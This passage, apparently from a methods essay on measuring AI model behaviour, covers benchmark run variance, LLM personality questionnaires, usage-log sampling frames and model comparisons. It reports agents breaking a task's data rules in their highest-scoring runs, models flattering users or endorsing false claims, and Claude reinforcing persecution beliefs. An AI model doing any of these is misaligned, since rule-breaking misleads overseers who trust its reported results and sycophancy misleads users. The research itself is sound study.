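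Variation is often larger for agents, models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, because the computing systems that run models also introduce small differences. It did change some results, and one agent using DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 per cent of tasks at its recommended temperature but 20.4 per cent at zero.

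In a different agent program, the same model solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on average. It solved 53 per cent at least once in five tries and 15.5 per cent all five times. If every task had been equally hard for it, those figures would have been 88 per cent and almost zero. Both B and W must therefore be substantial.

The variance formula gives rough sizes for both. This agent's scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Every run used the same 500 tasks, so that figure reflects only the variation within tasks, and W is 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. B + W is 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.23, so B is also about 0.11. When a single run is used to estimate the score on similar tasks in general, its standard error is therefore about 2.1 points, not 1.5. Wang criticises published benchmarks that base their error bars only on repeated runs, because those error bars leave out the variation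 due to the choice of questions.

For other agents, the variance divides very differently between B and W. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test for agents that operate a computer, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 tasks. The model earned full credit every time on 42 tasks, four times on two and never on six. More than 90 per cent of the variance lay between tasks, so further runs would have added very little. *AgentLens* (2026) tested GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen because it was likely to be unstable. The model passed 15 of the 32 scenarios in all five runs, failed one in all five and had mixed results on the other 16.

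Even so, GLM-5.1's overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than 1 point out of 100 between runs, because lucky and unlucky results mostly cancelled out. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) reports a similar contrast for agents that speed up software. Their overall scores varied by 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds, while the same agent's result on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. An overall score can therefore be stable even when behaviour is very unpredictable on the one task a particular user cares about.

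Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied that user's situation. They had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Results typically varied more between runs of the same pairing than average results did between pairings. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 per cent of the time.

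In 10 of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, the agent broke the task's rules about which data it could use. At that rate, someone who ran an agent three times would have about a 9 per cent chance of seeing a violation, and might well take that run for the best result.

A model can give consistent answers across runs and still be wrong. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics questions in five rounds. When the models were asked for an answer without an explanation, their consistency averaged 0.86 on a scale where 1 means the same answer every time, but only 55 per cent of those answers were right.

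### What to report

A percentage alone leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it. Miller recommends publishing the number of questions, the number of clusters and the standard error with every benchmark score, and the same practice suits samples of real use. Results from these samples also need to be broken down by kind of context.

The developer who drew 2,000 exchanges to find out how often its model endorses false claims could report the result like this, assuming that each exchange came from a different user:

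| Kind of context | Exchanges | Showing the behaviour | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 1,500 | 15 | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Personal advice | 500 | 45 | 9.0% | 6.5% to 11.5% |
| All | 2,000 | 60 | 3.0% | 2.3% to 3.7% |

With this breakdown, someone comparing two months can check whether the overall rate rose because the model's behaviour changed or because a larger share of requests were for advice.

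The interval for advice is wide because only a quarter of the sample, 500 exchanges, is advice. If those exchanges had come from 50 people, ten from each, a ρ of 0.3 would widen the interval to between 4.2 and 13.8 per cent. The developer could narrow it by drawing 1,000 exchanges of each kind, and could then estimate the overall rate by weighting the two rates by their true shares of use. With these numbers, the overall estimate would also become slightly more precise, because programming exchanges vary so little that 1,000 are enough.

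Breaking the results into finer categories requires a larger sample and creates more opportunities for false alarms. If each of 20 kinds of context has its own 95 per cent interval, one of those intervals can be expected to miss the true rate by chance. Fixing the categories before looking at the results helps, as does checking any surprising result on a fresh sample.

To complete the report, the developer can have the model answer the 45 advice contexts again. If the model endorses the false claim in 40 of them, the fault is tied to particular requests that engineers can examine. If it does so in only four, the risk is small on each request but spread across requests for advice, and engineers will learn little about its cause from those 45 conversations.

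## Whether a model has stable patterns for repetition to reveal

Forty forms describe a student well because she has lasting tendencies that affect all of them. A model's equivalent is less obvious, but its most constant part is its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, which stay the same in every conversation until the developer releases a new version. A person tires, learns and changes mood during a week of ESM, but a model starts each conversation in the same state unless the product gives it memories of the user. The probability p_c of a behaviour is therefore practically fixed for a given context and settings.

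A model's character can change, though, even when its weights are fixed. Developers train a default manner into it, usually that of a helpful and polite assistant. A system prompt can replace that manner with a persona (a character for the model to play), and earlier turns of a conversation can shift it too. So although each p_c is stable, the values for different contexts may be only weakly related. A model that flatters users in one kind of conversation has something like a trait if it tends to flatter them in other kinds too. Otherwise, a sample describes only the kinds of context it came from.

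### Personality questionnaires

Much of the research on this question uses questionnaires written for people. Most measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model rates how well statements such as "I worry about things" apply to it, typically from 1 to 5.

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the ratings depend on how the questions are presented. The team used a test suite called PERSIST to collect over 2 million responses from 25 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), mainly from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They put the questions in 250 different orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. Most tests ran at temperature zero, so there was almost no randomness in the models' choice of words.

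Changing the order of the questions alone changed the answers. Larger models' answers varied less, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points on the 5-point scale. Keeping the earlier questions in the conversation made the four largest models more consistent and the 19 smaller ones much less consistent. Step-by-step reasoning usually increased the variation, including in a smaller test of two Claude models. Rewriting the statements to suit a language model (for example, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects") did not reduce the variation.

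Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour. This doesn't follow from their results, because people also vary widely between occasions, while their averages in Fleeson's distributions of states stay very steady. If the shifts on different statements were independent, a trait score averaged over nine statements would vary by only about 0.1 points. A more serious doubt is whether the averages measure personality at all.

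Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested this on 46 open-weight models and ten commercial models from the Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Qwen and Grok families. They used a 300-item Big Five questionnaire in which agreeing with roughly half the items for each trait indicates less of that trait. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". A respondent who favours one end of the scale regardless of an item's content will give similar ratings to both.

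Let F be the average rating on the forward items, R the average on the reversed items and m the midpoint of the scale. The two influences then separate:

trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a person averages 4.2 on the forward neuroticism items and 1.8 on the reversed ones. On a scale with a midpoint of 3, the trait score is 4.2 and the bias is zero. A model that averages 4.2 and 3.8 has a trait score of 3.2, close to neutral, and a bias of 1. On a questionnaire with only forward items, the model would look as neurotic as the person.

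The forward and reversed averages correlated negatively among 20,993 people (−0.69 to −0.82), as expected if people differ mainly in their traits, but positively among the models (+0.61 to +0.81). Meyer and colleagues calculate that bias accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of those between people. The commercial models were less biased than the open-weight ones but more biased than the average person.

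Repetition doesn't remove this problem, because each model's bias is fairly stable and affects every answer, like a student's habit of never marking above 5. Across 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks, models looked most reliable where almost all items were scored in the same direction, with the usual reliability coefficient reaching 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, agreement between items fell to about zero.

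A larger survey also found that the questionnaires barely distinguish between models. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits were correlated at 0.92 or more, which made them effectively one trait.

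Other researchers have found more stability. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), repeated questionnaires gave profiles that were partly specific to each model, although models were harder to recognise from their answers in another language. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also reports coherent and relatively stable profiles, but does not compare them with the models' behaviour. A stable response bias could produce some of this stability.

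*Machine individuality* (2026) avoids that explanation by having models rate words on 14 qualities, such as how moral or exciting they are. After the analysis removed the ratings that models share and each model's general tendency to rate high or low, individual patterns still made up 4.8 to 34.0 per cent of the variance. Models therefore differ in lasting ways, even if human personality scales describe the differences poorly. Meyer and colleagues also warn against concluding that models have no dispositions, because the instruments may be at fault.

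### Self-descriptions and behaviour

A stable profile helps predict a model's conduct only if the model acts in line with it. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared questionnaire scores with behaviour in 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. The behavioural tests covered risk-taking in a card game, social bias, honesty about confidence, and sycophancy. For sycophancy, the model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion.

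Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and behaviours were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the same direction as in people, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Telling the models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-rated agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave way to the user.

Broad traits only weakly predict single acts in people too, so the same group tried more specific questions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards the behaviour being tested. They ran each model in about 54 configurations, which differed in temperature, system prompt and the slant of the questionnaire. The behavioural test came either later in the same conversation or in a new one.

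| Behaviour | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one conversation and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

All the figures are correlations. The last column shows whether configurations that produced more of a behaviour after the questionnaire also produced more of it without the questionnaire. They almost always did for implicit bias, but there was no relationship for sycophancy, because models tended to adopt whatever policy they had just considered in the questionnaire. Diener and Larsen found a similar contrast in their students, who were consistent between work and recreation in life satisfaction but not in sociability.

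These correlations show that an earlier turn of a conversation can largely determine some behaviours and barely affect others. Because they compare configurations of the same model, they don't show whether the most sycophantic of several models stays the most sycophantic elsewhere.

A questionnaire written for models did no better at predicting behaviour. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Their scores on the five resulting scales hardly changed between runs, with correlations of at least 0.965.

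Contreras then gave each model 20 everyday prompts five times and had 151 people rate 300 of the 2,500 outputs. On average, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at only 0.09 with these ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. The correlation was higher for wordiness, at 0.40. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) found that questionnaire scores for sexism, racism and morality sometimes correlated negatively with behaviour.

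Contreras's ratings give more support for sampling behaviour directly. When each model's ratings were split at random into two halves, the reliability of the full set was 0.62 for guardedness and 0.31 for the least reliable scales. The median number of ratings per model was only 37. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take about 200 ratings per model for guardedness and about 740 for the weakest scales, if further ratings were like the first ones. So people could see real differences between models in how cautiously they behaved, and repetition would make the measurements more precise. But all the outputs came from the same 20 prompts, so the differences might not persist in other situations.

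### The same instructions in different settings

In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) kept the persona the same and changed the situation. They told an agent to be high or low in one of the Big Five traits and had it talk to a second agent with no assigned personality. The four settings were small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a museum fire, and a conversation with someone in distress. The agents could reach an agreement in two of the settings, and the table shows how often they did.

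| Assigned trait | Refund dispute, high | Refund dispute, low | Museum fire, high | Museum fire, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Extraversion | 10% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Agreeableness | 20% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Neuroticism | 0% | 10% | 90% | 30% |

Averaged over the ten personas, the agents agreed 7 per cent of the time in the dispute and 65 per cent in the museum task, so the setting mattered far more than most of the personas did. Agreeable agents reached agreement 20 points more often than disagreeable ones in both settings, which is the pattern a trait should produce. The differences for extraversion and neuroticism reversed direction between the settings. Every rate is a multiple of 10 per cent, so the number of conversations was probably small, and a reversal from 10 to 20 per cent could easily be chance.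 Agreement also depends on the second agent.

The agents' language varied much less across settings than their decisions did. On a standard measure of positive-emotion words, agreeable agents scored 10.3 or 10.4 in all four settings, and disagreeable ones scored 4.6 or 4.7. Models also have recognisable styles without any persona. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a trained classifier identified with very high accuracy which model had written a text, and this held across different sets of prompts. A developer may therefore find that a model's tone is more stable between contexts than its decisions.

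Han, Kwon and Gratch interpret the differences between settings as sensible adaptation, like a sociable person becoming more businesslike in a negotiation. That is plausible, but sensible changes are no easier to predict than other changes unless someone has measured the model in both settings.

*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers more situations but relies mostly on questionnaires. It places models in six locations, such as a bar or a workplace, and six life events, such as marriage or losing a job. Its 39,240 personality records come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b, and from two agent programs, AutoGen and CAMEL, that ran on GPT-4o-mini.

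Without an assigned situation, each system's personality profile hardly varied over five trials. When the assigned situation was a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion score fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism score rose by 11.6, on scales with a maximum of 60. These changes show how well the model can play a divorced person, but not that it would behave differently when a user mentions a divorce.

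The agent programs provide more relevant evidence. AutoGen, running on GPT-4o-mini, lost nearly 20 points on conscientiousness in several locations, while GPT-4o-mini on its own typically lost about 2. The "person" that a sample describes may therefore have to be a whole product, including its instructions and surrounding software, rather than the model's weights alone. Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-OSS-120b a reasoning test in different situations, but they report in one passage that stressful situations harmed its reasoning and in another that such situations helped it.

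### Values and risks in real conversations

Anthropic has looked for patterns in large samples of real use. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from its Claude.ai service over one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the answers required judgement, not just facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the answers in 91 per cent of the original sample.

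A Claude model then read each conversation and listed the values that the answers expressed. The team counted as a value any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to influence an answer. Human reviewers who checked the labels judged them accurate 98.8 per cent of the time. The list came to 3,307 different values, and five were much more common than the rest:

| Value | Share of conversations |
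|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% |
| Professionalism | 22.9% |
| Transparency | 17.4% |
| Clarity | 16.6% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% |

Some values, such as transparency, appeared across many kinds of conversation. Others depended on the task. Claude tended to express "healthy boundaries" when people asked for relationship advice, "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics. It also responded to users' values, often repeating "authenticity" when they expressed it and expressing "honesty" when they expressed "deception". In the 3.0 per cent of conversations where it strongly resisted the user, values such as preventing harm became prominent.

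These links resemble the situation-behaviour profiles that some psychologists regard as the stable part of personality. A value tied to an uncommon task will be rare overall, even if Claude expresses it reliably in that task. Three quarters of the values appeared less than 0.04 per cent of the time, so a sample of 1,000 conversations would be more likely than not to miss any given one.

Huang and colleagues found very similar results for the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the patterns seem to persist between versions. But the study includes only Anthropic's models, and any competent assistant might mention boundaries when giving relationship advice, so part of what looks like Claude's character may come from the task.

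Anthropic's later study of harmful influence, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), raises the same difficulty about users. The researchers examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, which according to The Decoder came from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", their term for the risk that a conversation gives someone false beliefs, replaces their own moral judgement or leads them to act against their values. In some cases Claude confirmed elaborate beliefs about persecution, and in others it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word.

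Severe cases were rare. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports severe distortion of beliefs in 1 in 1,300 conversations and of actions in 1 in 6,000, or about 1,150 and 250 conversations in a sample of 1.5 million. The potential for harm was concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships and health. It was also higher when users showed signs of vulnerability, which were severe in about 1 in 300 conversations. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm positively more often than usual, so a developer who relied on complaints would probably have missed many of them.

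These rates depend on the users as well as the model. A conversation counts partly because someone hands over a decision or asks for a script, and the same model would have a lower rate among people who ask only about programming. Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had left feedback. The rise was clearest after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But different people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more, so the rise doesn't show that the newer models behaved worse. Replaying the same conversations with the old and new models would separate a change in the model from a change in its users.

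### From an average to new contexts

Any system that produces outputs has a behaviour rate, whether or not it has traits. Suppose a chatbot's rate of flattery for each kind of task were set by a separate roll of the dice. A random sample of its use would estimate its overall rate as accurately as it would for any other system. But if the sample contained only programming and personal advice, it would provide no information about how often the chatbot flatters people who want help with a contract.

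Real models probably fall somewhere between this chatbot and a person with strong traits. The developer described earlier has a model that endorses false claims in 1 per cent of programming exchanges and 9 per cent of advice exchanges. If a new customer expects 80 per cent of its requests to be for advice and the rest to be for programming, the developer can weight the two rates accordingly and predict an overall rate of 7.4 per cent. This prediction assumes that advice exchanges in the new product resemble those in the old one, and AutoGen's results suggest that changing the surrounding software can make that assumption false.

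The sample contains no contracts, so predicting the rate for them requires evidence that behaviour in different kinds of task is related. The developer could replay the same programming and advice exchanges with a dozen models and check whether those that endorse the most false claims in one also do so in the other. Diener and Larsen made this comparison between work and recreation. A high correlation would make it reasonable to expect a model that does badly on both to do badly on contracts too. The developer would have to repeat the check for each behaviour, because a model may be consistent across tasks in one behaviour but not in another.

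## Which contexts are drawn, and which are left out

A random sample represents only the interactions that had some chance of being drawn. If the developer's logs contain no requests about contracts, even a larger sample of those logs won't show how the model handles such requests.

### The steps of a draw

A sample is drawn from a population, which is the full set of outputs that the developer wants to describe. "Every answer that version 2 gave to adults in the chat app in September" is specific enough to sample because it specifies the product, version, users and period, while "how our model behaves" is too vague.

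The developer then lists the interactions it can access. Statisticians call this list the sampling frame. It is nearly always smaller than the population, because some conversations leave no log and business agreements or privacy settings prevent access to others.

Next, the developer chooses a unit: the user, the conversation, the single message or, for agents, the whole run. The rate per answer can differ from the rate per user, and drawing conversations can give other results again. Take three people who used a chatbot in the same week:

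| User | Conversations | Answers received | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 60 | 12 |
| Ben | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Chloe | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Each of Ben's conversations had ten answers, one of them flattering. The same week then gives four different rates:

| What the developer draws | Rate of flattery |
|---|---|
| One of the 100 answers | 15% |
| A user, then one of that user's answers | 10% |
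| A conversation, then one of its answers | 3.6% |
| A conversation, which counts if any answer in it flatters | 28.6% |

Drawing answers gives Ana 60 per cent of the weight, drawing users gives her a third, and drawing conversations gives her a fourteenth. Each of the resulting rates is correct, but a reader has to know which unit was drawn to interpret it.

OpenAI has used two of these designs. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled conversations and then picked one message from each. For its later public usage data, OpenAI samples evenly over messages, and it warns that some of the reported shares differ as a result.

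Heavy users can dominate a sample of messages. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that the top 10 per cent of firms by AI use generate 8.3 times as much output per active user as typical firms. If every firm had the same number of active users and the other 90 per cent were all typical, the top 10 per cent would generate 48 per cent of the output. Use is also uneven within firms. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *How Organizations Use AI* that early-career workers send many more messages than senior ones.

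Agents make it harder to choose a sampling unit, because one run can involve hundreds of calls to the model. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, splits its work into small API calls, and the company's *Economic Index* report of March 2026 counts each one as a separate task. In a sample of calls, one run of 200 calls weighs as much as 200 people who each asked a single question. A call is a reasonable unit for something that happens in one step, such as deleting a file, but the developer needs to draw whole runs to measure a fault that builds up over many steps.

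Once the unit is fixed, every unit in the frame gets the same chance of being drawn. This can look wasteful when many units are nearly identical. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) sampled requests from more than 200 internal applications at the company T-Tech. Most requests came from templates in which only a name or a number changed, so a uniform draw contained many near-copies. Picking the most varied requests instead raised the average difference between two prompts from 0.65 to 0.94, but it badly distorted the mix of applications.

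The team compromised by grouping near-identical requests and giving each group a share of the sample proportional to the square root of its size. A template with 10,000 requests then gets ten times as many places as one with 100, rather than a hundred times as many. This suits a developer looking for varied faults, but to estimate a behaviour rate, the developer has to weight each group's result by its true share of use.

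The developer records the context along with the output. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, drew user messages at random from OpenAI's logs and kept each conversation up to and including the drawn message. A complete record would also include everything else in the context, and the model's version and settings.

### What the rest of the context changes

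Storing only the user's latest message would be cheaper and more private. The best evidence that this loses something important comes from Wang, Ho and Koyejo's *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (2025). They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Black women, Black men, White women and White men each made up a quarter of the participants.

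The participants logged into their own accounts, pasted in the researchers' prompts and copied the answers into a survey. Nine of the 13 prompts asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, restaurants, haircuts and companies. Two were medical questions from MMLU, and two came from ETHICS, a benchmark about basic moral concepts. For comparison, the researchers sent the same prompts repeatedly through the API to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These calls were stateless, meaning the model had no memory of earlier interactions.

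On each of the nine recommendation prompts, answers varied more in people's own accounts than in stateless calls, by all three measures the team used. When the prompt asked for companies, the stateless calls recommended Tesla 93 per cent of the time and Patagonia 91 per cent, compared with 35 and 37 per cent in people's accounts. On one of the medical questions, people's accounts produced all four possible answers.

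The 93 per cent is p_c for a single context containing only the question. Repeating the stateless call a million times would measure that one probability very precisely. The 35 per cent is an average over hundreds of people's contexts, so it is the relevant figure for how often users see Tesla recommended.

The team also tried to reproduce the effect with simulated users. They placed randomly chosen WildChat conversations, WildChat conversations related to the prompt, or a short description of a person before the prompt. The descriptions tended to produce the most varied answers, often more varied than those real users received. Simulated users can therefore add variety without matching what real users see, so a developer would need field data to calibrate them.

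Scores on a 514-question subset of MMLU varied across ten simulated users by an amount comparable to the 3.7 points between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. On 23 per cent of questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer with random conversation histories that it had not given in ten stateless runs. Some of those answers would probably have appeared in another ten stateless runs, so this percentage overstates the effect of the histories.

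The study has other limits. It used real accounts, but nobody in it had asked for company recommendations of their own accord. It covered only thirteen prompts, and both models are now old. The researchers chose the four benchmark questions because the answers already varied in stateless calls, so these questions can't show how often context changes an answer in general.

The comparison also mixes two causes. Wang, Ho and Koyejo attribute the gap to personalisation, but a chat product differs from the API in its system prompt and tools too. Wang, Baumann and colleagues found differences between the chat product and the API even with memory and chat history switched off. Whichever cause is larger, researchers can't reproduce what the user saw from a record that leaves out the system prompt or the memory.

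### Contexts outside the frame

Every large sample of real use so far leaves out whole categories of interaction. Three examples from 2025 and 2026 show how much the frames omit:

| Sample | Source | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models | Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees, business (Enterprise) accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files |
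| OpenAI's public usage data | ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to December 2025 | Users who opted out or gave an age under 18, deleted conversations, deactivated or banned accounts |
| Anthropic's pilot for outside researchers | Claude.ai and Claude Code users on personal plans | Team, Enterprise and API customers, and Claude Code users who had not opted in |

Some contexts are left out because users have refused consent or because agreements with business customers restrict the use of their data. Williams and colleagues also left out attached files, which their software could not process. They therefore describe their rates as most representative of "this filtered slice of production traffic".

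Missing contexts have the same effect as the busy nurse's unanswered signals in ESM, which a longer study can't make up for. If a frame covers a share c of all outputs, the error from leaving out the rest is:

bias = (1 − c) × (rate inside the frame − rate outside it)

Suppose a frame covers 70 per cent of a model's outputs, and the behaviour appears in 2 per cent of the outputs inside the frame and 8 per cent of those outside it. The true rate is then 3.8 per cent. A million random draws from the frame would give an estimate of about 2 per cent with a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points, but the estimate would still be about 1.8 percentage points too low. Without any information about the missing 30 per cent, the developer could say only that the true rate lies between about 1.4 and 31.4 per cent.

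The bias disappears if behaviour is the same inside and outside the frame, but the available evidence suggests that at least the tasks differ. In consumer ChatGPT, practical guidance, information and writing make up nearly 80 per cent of conversations, and programming a relatively small share. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues found that business accounts also do a lot of writing, but alongside data analysis, finance, and legal and regulatory work. OpenAI says its figures for individual accounts, which omit Enterprise and Codex, probably underrepresent business and technical use.

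Use can also move out of the sampling frame. According to Anthropic, the share of computing and mathematical tasks on Claude.ai fell by 18 per cent between August 2025 and February 2026, while it rose by 14 per cent in the API. Someone who sampled only Claude.ai would have seen programming become less common, but not that it was moving to the API.

Other exclusions may remove few conversations but still matter for particular behaviours. Excluding banned accounts removes many of the people who tried hardest to misuse the model. People who delete a conversation or use a temporary chat may be discussing something they want to keep private, and someone who attaches a file may be asking about a medical report or a contract. Nobody outside the companies can check how much these conversations differ from the ones sampled.

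The simplest remedy is to report the result as a rate for the frame, along with the frame's share of all use. A better one is to collect a small sample from the use that the frame leaves out. In the example above, 500 outputs from outside the frame would give an estimate of the 8 per cent rate there with a standard error of about 1.2 points. Combining the two samples would then give the overall rate to within about 0.7 points, 95 per cent of the time. Another million draws from inside the frame would be far less useful. A developer might get the outside sample by asking business customers for permission, although those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

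### Privacy and access

A fuller record of a context reveals more about the user. A faithful replay needs memory and attached files, which are often the most personal parts. Developers hold nearly all of this material. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), outsiders can either rely on analyses that companies publish, which often address the companies' own questions, or use public datasets such as WildChat, which lean towards casual use.

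Anthropic tried a third arrangement in its pilot. Research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the non-profit METR, which evaluates AI models, designed their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. A Claude model read each conversation and answered the researchers' questions about it, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user. The groups saw only descriptions of categories and the number of conversations in each.

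Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but otherwise had no say in the findings. It altered or removed categories covering 3.0 to 4.3 per cent of conversations in the three studies, mostly because those categories described ways around its safeguards. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, although they linked one category to a popular open-source project.

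The answers depend on how a question is worded, and mistakes are harder to find because nobody could read the conversations to check. The groups tested their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic removed one Oxford question because it suspected the prompt was badly worded. The system also drops any category with too few users or conversations, and Anthropic writes in its appendix that it plans to raise this minimum substantially. A higher minimum would protect people better but hide more of the uncommon behaviour that a safety researcher might want to count.

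Data donation avoids the company's filters. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right of access under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories and gave them to researchers. A study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), paid people to export their full histories. A complete history lets a researcher draw random moments from one person's use, which is closer to ESM than the company samples are.

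But donors are volunteers, and 66 per cent of those in the four-country study were men. The first study also missed light users, because it accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Similarly, few manual workers agreed to carry a pager for the Chicago group.

### Comparing two models

People usually choose which model to use, partly based on the task. On paid Claude.ai accounts, users picked Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, for 55 per cent of computing and mathematical tasks and 45 per cent of educational ones. The gap was wider between occupations, with Opus handling 34 per cent of software developers' tasks on Claude.ai and 12 per cent of tutors'. Anthropic found that API customers' choice of model varied with the task about twice as strongly.

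Random samples from two models therefore contain different work. In this example, the two models behave identically on each kind of request:

| Model | Share of requests about programming | Rate in programming | Rate in personal advice | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1% | 9% | 2.6% |
| B | 30% | 1% | 9% | 6.6% |

Model B looks two and a half times as bad as model A only because more of its users want advice. Statisticians call this confounding because the users' needs affect both the choice of model and the result.

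Comparing the models within each kind of request solves the problem in this table, but it fails when the log doesn't record the important difference. For example, among people who ask for advice, those in the worst trouble may prefer model B. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes brief summaries, chooses a model with a reputation for brevity and then rates it highly. In programming, the difficulty of a project can affect both which assistant a developer uses and whether the assistant's fix works.

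One remedy is for the developer to send each new conversation to model A or model B at random. On average, the two models then receive the same mix of users and tasks, even in characteristics that nobody has recorded. These experiments tend to be small because random assignment overrides people's choice of model. They also require releasing both models to real users.

The other remedy is replay, which gives both models the same mix of tasks without exposing live users to either. But nobody receives the replayed answers, so there is no record of whether the user was satisfied or the advice helped.

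Jin and Syrgkanis work out how to combine the two. The experiment supplies r(x, m), the average score that people gave to answer m in context x. Replay supplies the answers that each model would produce in that context. The value of model a in context x is then:

value(x, a) = average of r(x, m) over the answers m that a produces on replay

If someone wants an article summarised, replay might show that model A writes a short summary 70 per cent of the time and model B 20 per cent. If people in the experiment scored short summaries 0.8 on average and long ones 0.5, A's value in this context is 0.71 and B's is 0.56. Averaging these values over contexts gives each model's overall value.

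The paper proves that the experiment and the replays are enough to recover each model's value. The experiment assigns models to people at random, and people's hidden preferences don't affect what the models write, so the people who score a particular answer are representative of everyone in that context. This isn't true of an ordinary log, where people chose the model they used. A large log of ordinary use can make the estimate more precise, but the comparison is valid without it.

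A big enough experiment could also estimate these values without replay, since the theorem covers only models that took part in the experiment. Replay is useful because experiments are small, and it lets a few hundred scores inform judgements about many more answers.

The theorem also assumes that each context is complete and that the exchange is a single round. If a product gives the model a memory of the user that isn't in the log, the user's hidden traits affect the answer and the proof no longer holds. The field study of 800 users suggests this could happen often. Long conversations violate the single-round assumption because users react to what the model has already written.

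Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of combining the data. One test used artificial scores, so the true values were known. The other two used real outputs: summaries of 48 news articles by 20 systems, and coding agents' repairs to faults from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers constructed the logs and experiments by resampling these outputs, so no real users chose between the models. The table gives some results for the summaries. Each figure is the average score lost by following a method's recommendation instead of using the best system for each article, so lower is better.

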